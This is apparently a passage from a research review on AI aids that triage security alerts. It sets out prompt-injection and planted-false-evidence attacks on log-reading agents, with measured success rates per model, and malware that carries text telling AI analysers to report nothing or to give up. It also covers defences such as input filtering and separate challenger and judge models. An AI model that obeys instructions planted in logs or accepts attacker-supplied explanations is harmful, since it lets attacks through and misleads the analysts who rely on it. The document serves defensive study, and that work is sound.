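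In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report higher success rates from tests of three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. These figures combine hiding an attack with other aims, such as raising false alarms and extracting information, so they are not miss rates. Filtering the input, strengthening the model's instructions and checking its output together reduced the success rate to 8.4%. Filters that examine one entry at a time are particularly weak against attacks that spread their text over several entries, which succeeded 76.4% of the time.

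The Emerging Evaluations Project tested five small open models that an organisation could run on its own computers. The attack used a manipulated entry that was meant to make the model's summary direct analysts to the attacker's contact address. It succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs, but the rate varied widely with the number of entries. The attack succeeded 60.4% of the time with one manipulated entry among ten, but never with one among 50, even though the model received the manipulated entry every time.

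The attacker's text seems to have less influence when the aid reads it among other log entries. This helps less in triage, because an aid examining a single alert usually reads only a small selection of closely related evidence. The protection may also be weaker in larger models, which are better at finding one relevant line in a long text.

### Large differences between models

The choice of model can matter more than any of these defences. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models from seven companies as agents that read a cloud system's logs to diagnose faults and could run commands to fix them. Shah wrote 32 malicious texts, placed them in realistic logs and reports, and tested each model on every text five times, for 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

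The table shows how often each model issued the attacker's command unchanged, first when its instructions allowed repairs and then when they forbade them. The last column shows how often the model flagged the text as suspicious when repairs were allowed.

| Model | Repairs allowed | Repairs forbidden | Flagged the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 6% |
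| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

Disguising the attack made it much more effective. GPT-4o resisted one blatant text in all five trials, but in all five it carried out the command in another text that was disguised as routine repair advice. Among commercial filters, Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts when they appeared outside the logs. Amazon's filter did not inspect this kind of input.

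Shah also warns that recognising an attack is different from resisting it. Sonnet never issued the attacker's exact command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19% of the attack trials. It issued none in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the malicious text probably had some influence. Opus issued dangerous commands in 16% of the attack trials but also in 18% of the harmless ones, so some of what looks like successful steering may just be an agent attempting repairs too readily.

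Forbidding repairs nearly eliminated the problem for every model except Llama. Such a rule protects a triage aid less, because the aid can do harm without running a command. Its verdict is enough to close the alert, and Shah did not test verdicts.

### False evidence without orders

An attacker can also mislead a model without telling it to do anything. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes an attack on agents that investigate faults in computer systems. The attack used only what any visitor could do on the target's website. It planted in the system's own records a false but plausible explanation of a fault and a harmful remedy, such as going back to an insecure version of a program.

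The researchers tested each of the 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful remedies five times. The agents adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 trials. Even the more advanced agent design with the newer model did so in 82% of its trials.

The researchers tried ten standard prompt injections against the same kind of agent, in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In more than half of those runs, the agent correctly reported that somebody was attacking the system. It mostly did not report an attack when it read the false explanations. Detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all of the false explanations, and a third, academic detector missed 85%.

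The agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing by adding correct details about the system that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of a program. An engineer who checked those details would find them accurate and might trust the rest. Bono's analysts were similarly misled by wrong "harmless" verdicts with plausible explanations, but here the agent itself would produce the persuasive explanation.

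Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to carry over to security operations, but they did not test it there. It might not, because a repair agent looks for accidental faults, whereas a security aid works where deception is to be expected. But an attacker who wants an alert closed only needs a believable innocent explanation. Nearly half of the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied had a legitimate explanation, so a false one would resemble those the aid routinely handles.

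It is also unclear whether people would do better, because the researchers did not show the same records to human engineers, who might have believed some of the false explanations too. Following orders found in a log is a weakness peculiar to language models, but anyone who relies on records that an opponent can influence can be misled by false evidence.

### Do stronger models close the gap?

Most of the models in these studies are old or small. Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o mini, Pasquini and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the Emerging Evaluations Project used models that were small even when new. Shah's Claude models date from early 2026, and Anthropic has released several since, most recently those described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

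Results in this field age quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier findings, and it predicted that blunt orders would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time. The real figure was 0%, even with a small model. Their own results may be just as outdated in a year or two.

Developers now report resistance to prompt injection in system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that they publish with new models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% against Opus 4.6 and 14% against Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos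 Preview, achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

This is a large improvement in a few months. The same figures show that Sonnet 4.6 was not immune, despite its perfect score in Shah's test. Shah wrote the malicious texts in advance instead of adapting them to each model, and a more determined attacker would presumably have found one that worked.

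How well a model resists these attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

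If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. More than a fifth of the attacks still failed after that many, which suggests that attackers succeed quickly in some situations and fail in others whatever they try. The average success rate per attempt is therefore of limited use to a security team, which needs to know whether its own aid has a weak spot. An attacker with a copy of the aid can search for one without time pressure.

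An attack's success also depends on how the instructions reach the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model had a low failure rate when attackers typed instructions directly into a chat, but that attacks succeeded more often when the instructions arrived through tools and external content, which is how they would reach a triage aid.

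These tests mostly measure whether an agent takes an action the attacker wants, but a triage aid can also do harm by taking no action. They also focus on instructions, and a model that ignores every order in a log may still accept a false explanation, because its job is to weigh explanations. Pasquini and colleagues found GPT-4.1 modestly harder to mislead than GPT-4o, so more capable models may also be better at spotting evidence that doesn't fit. Finding out how much better would require new tests with current models. On present evidence, stronger models have probably overcome most of the vulnerability to inserted instructions but remain vulnerable to false evidence.

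An organisation might not use the strongest model anyway, because of the cost. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that Fable 5.2 reads. Suppose an alert and its evidence take up 20,000 tokens. Reading Vectra's average of 2,992 alerts a day would then cost about $480, which a large company could easily afford. Reading the 134,000 alerts that the US supercomputing centre received on its busiest days would cost about $21,000 a day, not counting what the model writes.

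A team with that many alerts has a strong reason to let a cheaper model sort them first. The Emerging Evaluations Project adds that some organisations prefer local models to keep sensitive data in-house. In either case, an attacker only has to fool the model that decides whether an alert gets further review.

### Treating incoming text as hostile

Pasquini and colleagues built the most successful defence in these studies, a filter that does not rely on the model's judgement. Before the agent reads a record, the filter replaces text an outsider could have written with a neutral label. An invented user name might become "User 12" wherever it appears. To set up the filter, the defenders send a marker through every public entry point they can find and see where it turns up in the logs.

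None of the attacks succeeded with the filter in place. The filter also had little effect on the agent's ordinary work. On 12 tasks of detecting, diagnosing or repairing faults, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 without it. Defenders have an advantage because they know their own system and can look for its entry points from the inside. They could still overlook one, and the filter may not work on records without a regular structure. It also does not stop an attacker who has already broken in and can influence the agent in other ways.

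The filter works so well because repair agents seldom need the outsider's text. A program that has run out of memory needs the same repair whatever the visitor typed. But in security work, the outsider's text is often the evidence. An aid could still recognise password guessing from 500 failed logins by "User 12". It could hardly judge an email without the sender's words, or recognise an attack in a web address if the filter had replaced the address with a label. Filtering will therefore protect some alerts much better than others, and reported emails may be among the hardest to protect.

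A compromise is to separate reading from deciding. The Emerging Evaluations Project describes a design from guidance by OWASP, a foundation that publishes advice on software security. One isolated model reads the untrusted text, and a second model, which never receives that text, controls the tools. The first model might report only whether an email asks for a password and where its links lead. An attacker could still try to influence those answers but would have less room to do so. The 33% success rate in Pandey and Bhujang's classification test shows that restricting the answers is not enough by itself.

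Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the aid to cite the specific evidence behind any "harmless" verdict. This would help if ordinary software could check the citation against something the attacker did not write. For instance, evidence that an address belongs to an approved scanner should come from the organisation's own list, not from a line in the log. They also recommend treating the model's output on severe alerts as advice, which would rule out closing those alerts automatically.

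A security team can also use failed injections to detect attackers. An ordinary customer has no reason to put instructions to an AI in a user name, so finding them there suggests that the sender may be an attacker. If every alert with suspected instructions went straight to an analyst, an attacker who tried a crude injection would risk being noticed. The two Claude models in Shah's test flagged more than 70% of the malicious texts, which would make this a useful alarm even though it would miss some. False evidence would trigger the alarm much less often because it contains no instructions.

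### Attempts in real malware

Malware writers have begun to include text aimed at AI models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, in June 2025. It contained instructions for any AI analysing it to abandon the task and report that it had found nothing. The program seemed unfinished, and Check Point's researchers thought it was a component or an experiment. When they gave its code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the instructions and continued the analysis. The researchers expected later attempts to be more numerous and more sophisticated.

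A year later, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, described a more elaborate example in *macOS.Gaslight* (2026). It is a working program that steals data from Apple computers, and SentinelLABS linked it with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages that imitate an AI analysis tool's operating environment and report errors such as a lack of memory. They seem intended to make the tool give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS also mentioned two other malicious programs containing text meant to disrupt AI analysis, one of them directed at Anthropic's Claude Code.

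There is no public evidence that any of these attempts worked. The attempts failed in Check Point's tests, and SentinelLABS does not report testing Gaslight's messages on any model. Those messages don't explain why none of the conventional scanners on VirusTotal had flagged Gaslight when SentinelLABS wrote its report, because those scanners don't follow instructions in the files they examine. PointGuard AI's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw Creates Indirect Prompt Injection Risk* describes a flaw that let outsiders write unfiltered text into the logs of a widely available AI assistant. The developers fixed the flaw, and the account describes a risk rather than an actual attack.

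Gaslight is still a worrying advance on the first attempt, because it uses the kind of method that worked in the laboratory. The 2025 program relied on blunt orders, which failed completely in Pandey and Bhujang's classification tests. Gaslight imitates structure, which succeeded in 96% of their undefended summaries. Whoever wrote Gaslight's messages evidently put more thought into them, though they may not have known of these results, and a current model might well ignore the messages.

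Gaslight also tries to stop the analysis, whereas most of the laboratory attacks try to get a "harmless" verdict. Its success therefore depends on what the organisation does with unfinished cases. If they go to an analyst, the trick draws attention to the malware. If the system drops them or closes them after a time limit, the malware gets through without anyone having judged it harmless. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way applies here, but an attacker could also exploit a rule that sends unfinished cases to analysts, by causing so many failures that the analysts are overloaded again.

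The lack of known successes is less reassuring than it seems. Researchers found these programs because somebody uploaded or collected the files and people examined them, but an injection that persuaded an aid to close an alert might never come to light. The known attempts may therefore be mostly those that failed or that nobody had yet used against a working aid. A team could look for successful injections with little effort by searching its closed alerts for text that addresses an AI, but it would not find false evidence this way.

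## What happened when intelligence services relied on machines

Intelligence services relied on machines long before malware writers began to address AI analysts, often against opponents with strong reasons to fool them. Four cases are known well enough to compare: an American sensor network in the Vietnam War, a Soviet system for predicting nuclear attack, Israeli signals intelligence before 7 October 2023, and the American strike on an Iranian school in 2026. The questions for each are which human limit the machine compensated for, what the machine did, whether an opponent exploited it, and what else could explain the outcome.

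### Igloo White

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungle of Laos. American pilots had trouble finding the trucks, which mostly drove at night and under trees. From December 1967 the US Air Force tried detecting them with sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes about 20,000 battery-powered sensors, most of which detected sound or vibrations in the ground. Aircraft dropped them along known routes, and other aircraft relayed their signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available sorted the data. Analysts could work out where a convoy was heading and how fast, and attack aircraft sometimes arrived within five minutes.

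The sensors were often good at detection. Even the Marines, who had opposed the wider project, acknowledged that the sensors tracked the attackers well during the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in 1968. Caine (1970), in an Air Force report also called *Igloo White*, cites a study that found truck counts based on the sensors "amazingly close" to what air controllers saw. The study came from the Seventh Air Force, which ran the bombing campaign and so was assessing its own work.

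Wind, thunder and frogs also set off many false alarms. A device for detecting engine ignition registered lightning as trucks and could not detect diesel engines. More seriously, the sensors could monitor only roads the Americans already knew about. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail undetected.

The most colourful stories of deception have the weakest evidence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, because one type of sensor detected people by their sweat and urine. The magazine doesn't report whether this worked. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history, reports that a North Vietnamese general believed his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle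 and the object fell more slowly. It says only that soldiers could then destroy, avoid or deceive the sensors, "perhaps" by playing a recording of truck noises.

Nalty gives firmer evidence of simpler methods, many of them aimed at the gunships that hunted the trucks. The North Vietnamese built dummy trucks out of rocks and logs, left burnt-out wrecks beside the road and lit fires to blind infrared equipment. Their engineers built new roads around many of the sensors. Some gunship crews also thought the enemy was listening to the target reports radioed from the centre in Thailand, because truck drivers seemed to react almost as quickly as the pilots did.

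One of North Vietnam's most effective countermeasures, in the dry season of 1971–72, was to move its heaviest traffic from late at night to late afternoon and early evening. The gunships' sensors worked badly in twilight, and anti-aircraft gunners could see the black aircraft against the pale sky. American fighter-bombers usually left at about that time so that they would land when the ground crews changed shifts. North Vietnam could find this gap by noticing when the attacks stopped, without knowing anything about the computers.

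Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control centre for a time, complained that American aircraft bombed much the same stretches of road every dry season. The enemy could therefore station repair crews and guns there in advance. This supports the worry that a consistent system is easier for an enemy to learn, although the consistency here came mostly from the people who planned the raids.

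### How the truck counts went wrong

The Seventh Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. The last figure was more than the US embassy in Laos believed North Vietnam owned. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later said that claims had at times been twice the enemy's whole truck fleet.

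These were counts of trucks hit, not of trucks detected, and the errors came largely from people and their rules. At first, a gunship crew could claim a truck as destroyed if a single small shell had stopped it, though the North Vietnamese were very good at repairs. By late 1971, a truck had to explode or burn to count as destroyed. Some gunships videotaped their attacks, but photo interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon research official, calculated that if the claims were right, every mile of the trail should have had at least ten wrecks. One gunship pilot insisted that nobody could make such large fires out of rocks and logs, but admitted that reconnaissance flights the next day usually found nothing.

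The critics' figures were hardly more reliable. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency simply discounted the pilots' claims by 75%. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the historian Eduard Mark, who found a rough match between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed. Nalty is less convinced, at least about 1971, when truck orders rose sharply. North Vietnam was then preparing a major offensive and may have been buying trucks for that.

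The claims also distorted the computer's results. The centre in Thailand divided the trail into six zones and used the sensors to count the trucks entering and leaving each one. A truck that did not drive on had either delivered its cargo or been hit, so analysts subtracted the reported kills from the trucks that stayed and counted the rest as deliveries. Suppose 100 trucks enter a zone and 60 leave. If pilots report 30 kills, the analysts conclude that 10 trucks have delivered their cargo. If the pilots destroyed only 10, the true number of deliveries is 30, so the estimate is a third of the true number even if the sensors counted every truck correctly.

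In 1971 the Seventh Air Force cut its own estimate by more than a third after doubts about its methods. The new figure was close to the centre's, which reassured planners. But both estimates relied on pilots' reports, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. The planners concluded that North Vietnam had supplies for only about a month of sustained combat and could not greatly increase its main forces' activity while American troops withdrew. North Vietnam invaded South Vietnam on 30 March 1972.

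The planners may have been partly right, which makes it harder to blame the miss on a machine. Colonel Herman Gilster, who had analysed the campaign for the Air Force, later suggested that North Vietnam attacked because its stocks really were running down. Nobody established how much of the supplies got through. For 1970–71, the Seventh Air Force first estimated that about 12% of the supplies entering Laos had reached the battlefield, and Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail arrived.

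Igloo White may also have addressed a problem, detecting targets, that mattered less than its designers thought. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, valued the sensors as a source of intelligence but said there were "more targets than we could handle" anyway. Nalty blames the campaign's failure on the jungle, the limits of the technology, poor knowledge of the trail and North Vietnam's freedom to decide when to fight. An army that can wait needs few supplies, so even much better detection might not have changed the outcome.

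### RYAN

Germany had taken the Soviet Union by surprise in 1941, and by the early 1980s Soviet leaders worried that the United States might do the same with nuclear missiles. The KGB responded with RYAN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". It combined a computer model with an enormous programme of watching for warning signs.

*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government later declassified in part, describes the Soviet computer model. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, that the balance between the Soviet Union and the United States had become too complicated to judge without one. About 200 employees fed it military, political and economic data. The model set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. Its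 designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a surprise attack at 60 but would have preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

The score measured relative strength, not whether anybody was planning an attack. The KGB assumed that the United States might strike if it became strong enough, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could look like a growing danger of war. The board suspects that a single number particularly appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

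The warning signs were a separate part of the programme. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents documents from the Stasi, East Germany's security service, including a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators from 1984–85. Soviet and East German spies were to watch the White House car park, the movements of officials and their families, and how the US National Archives treated its most important documents. Under other instructions, they were to check blood bank supplies. By 1986 the Stasi reported that it covered 226 of the indicators to some degree.

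Watching so many signs makes a real attack less likely to go unnoticed, but it also makes false alarms almost certain. If each of those 226 indicators independently had a 1% chance of looking suspicious for some harmless reason on any given day, at least one would look suspicious on about 90% of days. Surprise nuclear attacks are also so rare that practically every alarm will be false. RYAN reduced the danger of another surprise attack like the one in 1941, but increased the danger that the Soviet Union would start a war by mistake.

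Real indicators aren't independent either. A large military exercise can set off many of them at once, because it resembles preparation for war. In November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Nate Jones, a contributor to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, points out that Able Archer and the manoeuvres around it included several indicators on the later list, such as flying large numbers of troops to Europe, putting on protective gear and changing the format of nuclear orders. Counting these as separate warnings would have greatly exaggerated the evidence. Yet Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who wrote another of the essays, found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had weighted the indicators or decided how many would add up to a real warning.

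Soviet officers abroad might have filtered out some of the false alarms, but according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, they had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more. An officer in London might have known that a light was on late because of the cleaners, just as the university analysts knew about the students' network tunnels, but unlike the analysts, the officer was not supposed to dismiss the alert.

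During Able Archer, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of this and did nothing. The board thought they were right but had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told them how worried the Soviet leadership might be. Their inaction worked as a safeguard, but it was not part of RYAN, and RYAN's designers could not have counted on it.

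No opponent seems to have exploited RYAN deliberately, although it reacted to so much that it would have been easy to provoke. The United States may have misled it by accident. The board cites an FBI observation that American agencies had used double agents to pass the other side material, some of which could have suggested preparations for a first strike.

Accounts differ on how much the machine contributed to the danger. The board believed that the Soviet fear was real, but found it unclear how far the model influenced the Politburo and found no evidence of war plans based on the score. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including new American missiles in Europe that they calculated could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. Fischer is more sceptical that the fear was real. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman who launched RYAN, privately told the head of the Stasi that the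 Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. The last chairman of the KGB dismissed the programme as "window dressing".

RYAN may also have relied little on machines. The Stasi documents mention software problems that the two services apparently never solved, so people did most of the work using what amounted to a very long checklist. The rule that officers had to report information they did not believe would have caused trouble with or without a computer.

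American analysts meanwhile made the opposite mistake without relying on a machine. In two estimates in 1984, they stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board criticised them for explaining away facts that did not fit. It recommended that analysts set out several possible interpretations and consider both how likely each was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly.

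### Unit 8200 and 7 October

Before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence also explained away facts that did not fit its assumptions. The role of technology in that failure is harder to establish. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, collected far more than its staff could read. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, had argued in *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), published under his initials, that people were the bottleneck in turning data into targets and decisions, and that machines should do much more of the work.

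The Washington Post's *Israel built an "AI factory" for war* (2024) reported that the unit had shifted its staff towards engineering and away from Arabic and knowledge of the region. Some of the people the newspaper interviewed said this weakened the practice of letting even junior analysts take warnings to senior commanders. If they are right, this resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. After a machine finds a suspicious conversation, somebody still has to understand it and persist when a superior disagrees.

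The Israeli military's own investigations, published in 2025, blamed a long-held and mistaken belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. Later that year, a panel of former officers led by the reserve general Sami Turgeman reviewed those investigations and found that the military had failed to give warning even though it had good information. On this account, the problem was not that a machine had hidden something or that analysts were too overloaded to see it.

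Press reports support that account. The New York Times's *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (2023) described a document of about 40 pages that Israel had obtained, which set out much of what Hamas later did. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the idea as unrealistic. So at least one analyst in the unit still had the habit of warning, and the failure was in the response to the warning.

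Hamas encouraged the conception. It stayed out of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza, and gave the impression that it cared more about the economy and permits for Gazans to work in Israel than about fighting. This skillful deception influenced what Israeli officials believed, but there is no public evidence that Hamas studied Unit 8200's software or shaped its messages to get past it.

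The two explanations are compatible. A unit with fewer regional experts may have been less able to challenge a false belief, and a false belief also influences what an organisation tells its machines to look for. But the evidence about staffing comes mainly from interviews after a disaster, when many people had reasons to shift the blame and the military was investigating itself. Israeli intelligence also misjudged its enemies' intentions before the 1973 war, when it had no AI, so it is hard to argue that Unit 8200 would have foreseen the attack if it had kept its older methods.

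### The school in Minab

The most recent case used the most capable technology, and its facts are the least settled. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, the American military's data system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

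The human limit here was speed. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but because many people work in parallel, that is not how long each person had to check a target. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

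Nobody alleges that an attacker deceived the system. The mistake was also the opposite of a missed threat, since the strike treated a school as a target. If old information caused the mistake, it could have misled a human planner just as easily. A faster system could still have made things worse by giving people less chance to notice that the information was old, much as the Patriot crews had little chance to question their software. The unpublished findings would have to show whether that happened in Minab.

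### How much four cases can prove

These cases overrepresent failures, as accident reports do, because intelligence services seldom publicise the attacks they detect in time. The same sensors that did well at Khe Sanh disappointed elsewhere.

The cases are also weak evidence that an aid becomes the only thing an attacker needs to defeat. Only the North Vietnamese clearly adapted to the technology, and they also had the jungle and the freedom to wait. Hamas deceived people rather than the technology, and RYAN and Minab involve no known attacker. None of the four demonstrably failed because an opponent wrote something for a model to read, so they add nothing to the laboratory evidence on steering.

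To judge the machines fairly, we would also need to know how people would have done without them. The failures of 1941 and 1973 and the American estimates of 1984 suggest that people would often have done badly too. This partly supports the view that the human weakness already existed, although in most of these examples the trouble was a fixed belief rather than overload.

The cases are more informative about what happens to doubt inside an organisation. Officials questioned the truck claims during the bombing, KGB officers passed on warnings they did not believe, and an Israeli analyst recognised the plan. Each time, somebody had better information than the official account, but it had too little effect. Even this pattern warrants some caution, because every large organisation has doubters and historians mostly remember the ones who turned out to be right.

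## Does a second check fail on the same cases?

The usual remedy for an aid that misses threats is to add a second check, which helps only if it catches what the first missed and someone acts on it. Because analysts' time is scarce, that check may be another AI, or even the same model with different instructions.

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues tested several such arrangements with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through monitoring software and gave an AI the resulting alerts one at a time. The AI could search the recording for related events before closing each alert or escalating it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

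The five methods compared all used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. The simplest ran up to three searches and gave a verdict in one pass. Another chose each search based on the previous result, and a third ran that procedure three times and took a majority vote. The last two had the model check its own verdict, one by criticising and revising it and the other by writing and answering questions about it.

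The simplest method did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The majority vote missed 54.2% and the checking questions missed 70.2%, although both used more than five times as much computing. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a current model would probably miss fewer.

All five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts. Multiplying their miss rates suggests that only about nine would have escaped all five if the misses had been independent. A team could still catch the other 199, or 88% of all attack alerts, by escalating every alert that any method flagged, whereas the best single method caught 60%. The team would also escalate 143 harmless alerts, and its analysts would have to read 27% of the queue.

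### Why the methods missed attacks

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. The method that chose its searches one by one closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the AI looked in the wrong place, but the methods mostly treated it as a sign that the alert was harmless.

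Across the five methods, the AI closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Most were harmless, but 211 of them, or 18%, came from the attack. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole set, so the alerts closed after empty searches were no safer than alerts picked at random. An attacker might exploit this habit by using each address or file name only once, so that a search for related activity finds nothing.

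Self-review often made the verdicts worse. When the model criticised its own verdicts, it corrected 16 and made 79 correct ones wrong. Most of those 79 were harmless alerts that it now escalated, which wastes time but doesn't help an attacker. The checking questions did more damage. They corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong, and the number of attack alerts caught fell from 121 to 67.

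Closing an alert usually ends the matter, so it should require more investigation than escalating one. None of the five methods consistently investigated more before closing. They made roughly as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one.

### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among three AI roles. An investigator gathers evidence and writes a verdict. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides the case or asks for another search. The instructions describe closing an alert as the riskier decision and state that a search that finds nothing does not prove the alert harmless.

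On the same alerts, the new system missed only seven attack alerts, or 3.1%. It caught 23 of the 26 that every earlier method had missed. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier methods, but 218 of the 230 it sent were real. At about 11 cents per alert, processing the 2,992 daily alerts in Vectra's survey would cost roughly $325 a day.

The detailed results suggest that the challenger and the judge did not cause the fall in misses. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times and was right every time, but in every case it closed a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated. It never reversed the investigator's dismissal of an attack alert, and the challenger raised no strong objection to any of the seven misses. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone and the full system each missed four, though the second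 check reduced false alarms from five to one.

The improvement in catching attacks therefore seems to come mostly from a better first investigation. Only 10 of the new system's 225 attack investigations had at least one search that returned nothing, compared with 97 to 208 for each earlier method. Tsegai and colleagues also instructed the investigator that for some kinds of attack the alert itself may be the only evidence. They had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have given the new system an advantage.

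The test was also easier than a real queue. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, whereas on a real network harmless activity causes such errors too. A simple filter, designed with hindsight to escalate every alert from those two rules, would have missed five attack alerts, fewer than the new system did, and raised no false alarms.

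In a second recorded scenario with more varied attacks, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. The investigator missed the other one after searching for a web address that appeared only once in the recording, so the search returned only the original alert. The challenger and the judge then relied on the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the investigator. Both scenarios come from the same collection of recordings, and nobody was trying to fool the AI in either one.

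### Trusting another tool's assurance

A second AI can also go wrong by relying on false output from the first or from another tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models to look for security flaws in C and C++ code and gave them notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes were false, either listing a safety check that was missing from the code (a false assurance) or listing an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The study covered 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

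The models found a smaller share of real flaws, by up to 19 percentage points, when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised it for two configurations, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The analysts in Bono's trial were also more careful with alarms than with reassurances.

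The models could often have caught the false assurances. During ordinary audits, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao told it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false claims in the assurances, nearly as high a share as in the alarms. Not every model showed this pattern. One that flagged almost everything disputed both kinds of false note in more than half of its answers, and neither kind changed its verdicts.

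Rewording the instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as unproven raised its accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first test, but the gain on new code was small and may have been due to chance. A separate step that compared each note with the code and told the auditor which notes were wrong worked better. It raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66% on code that Liu and Gao had set aside for a final test. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

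### Noticing what is missing

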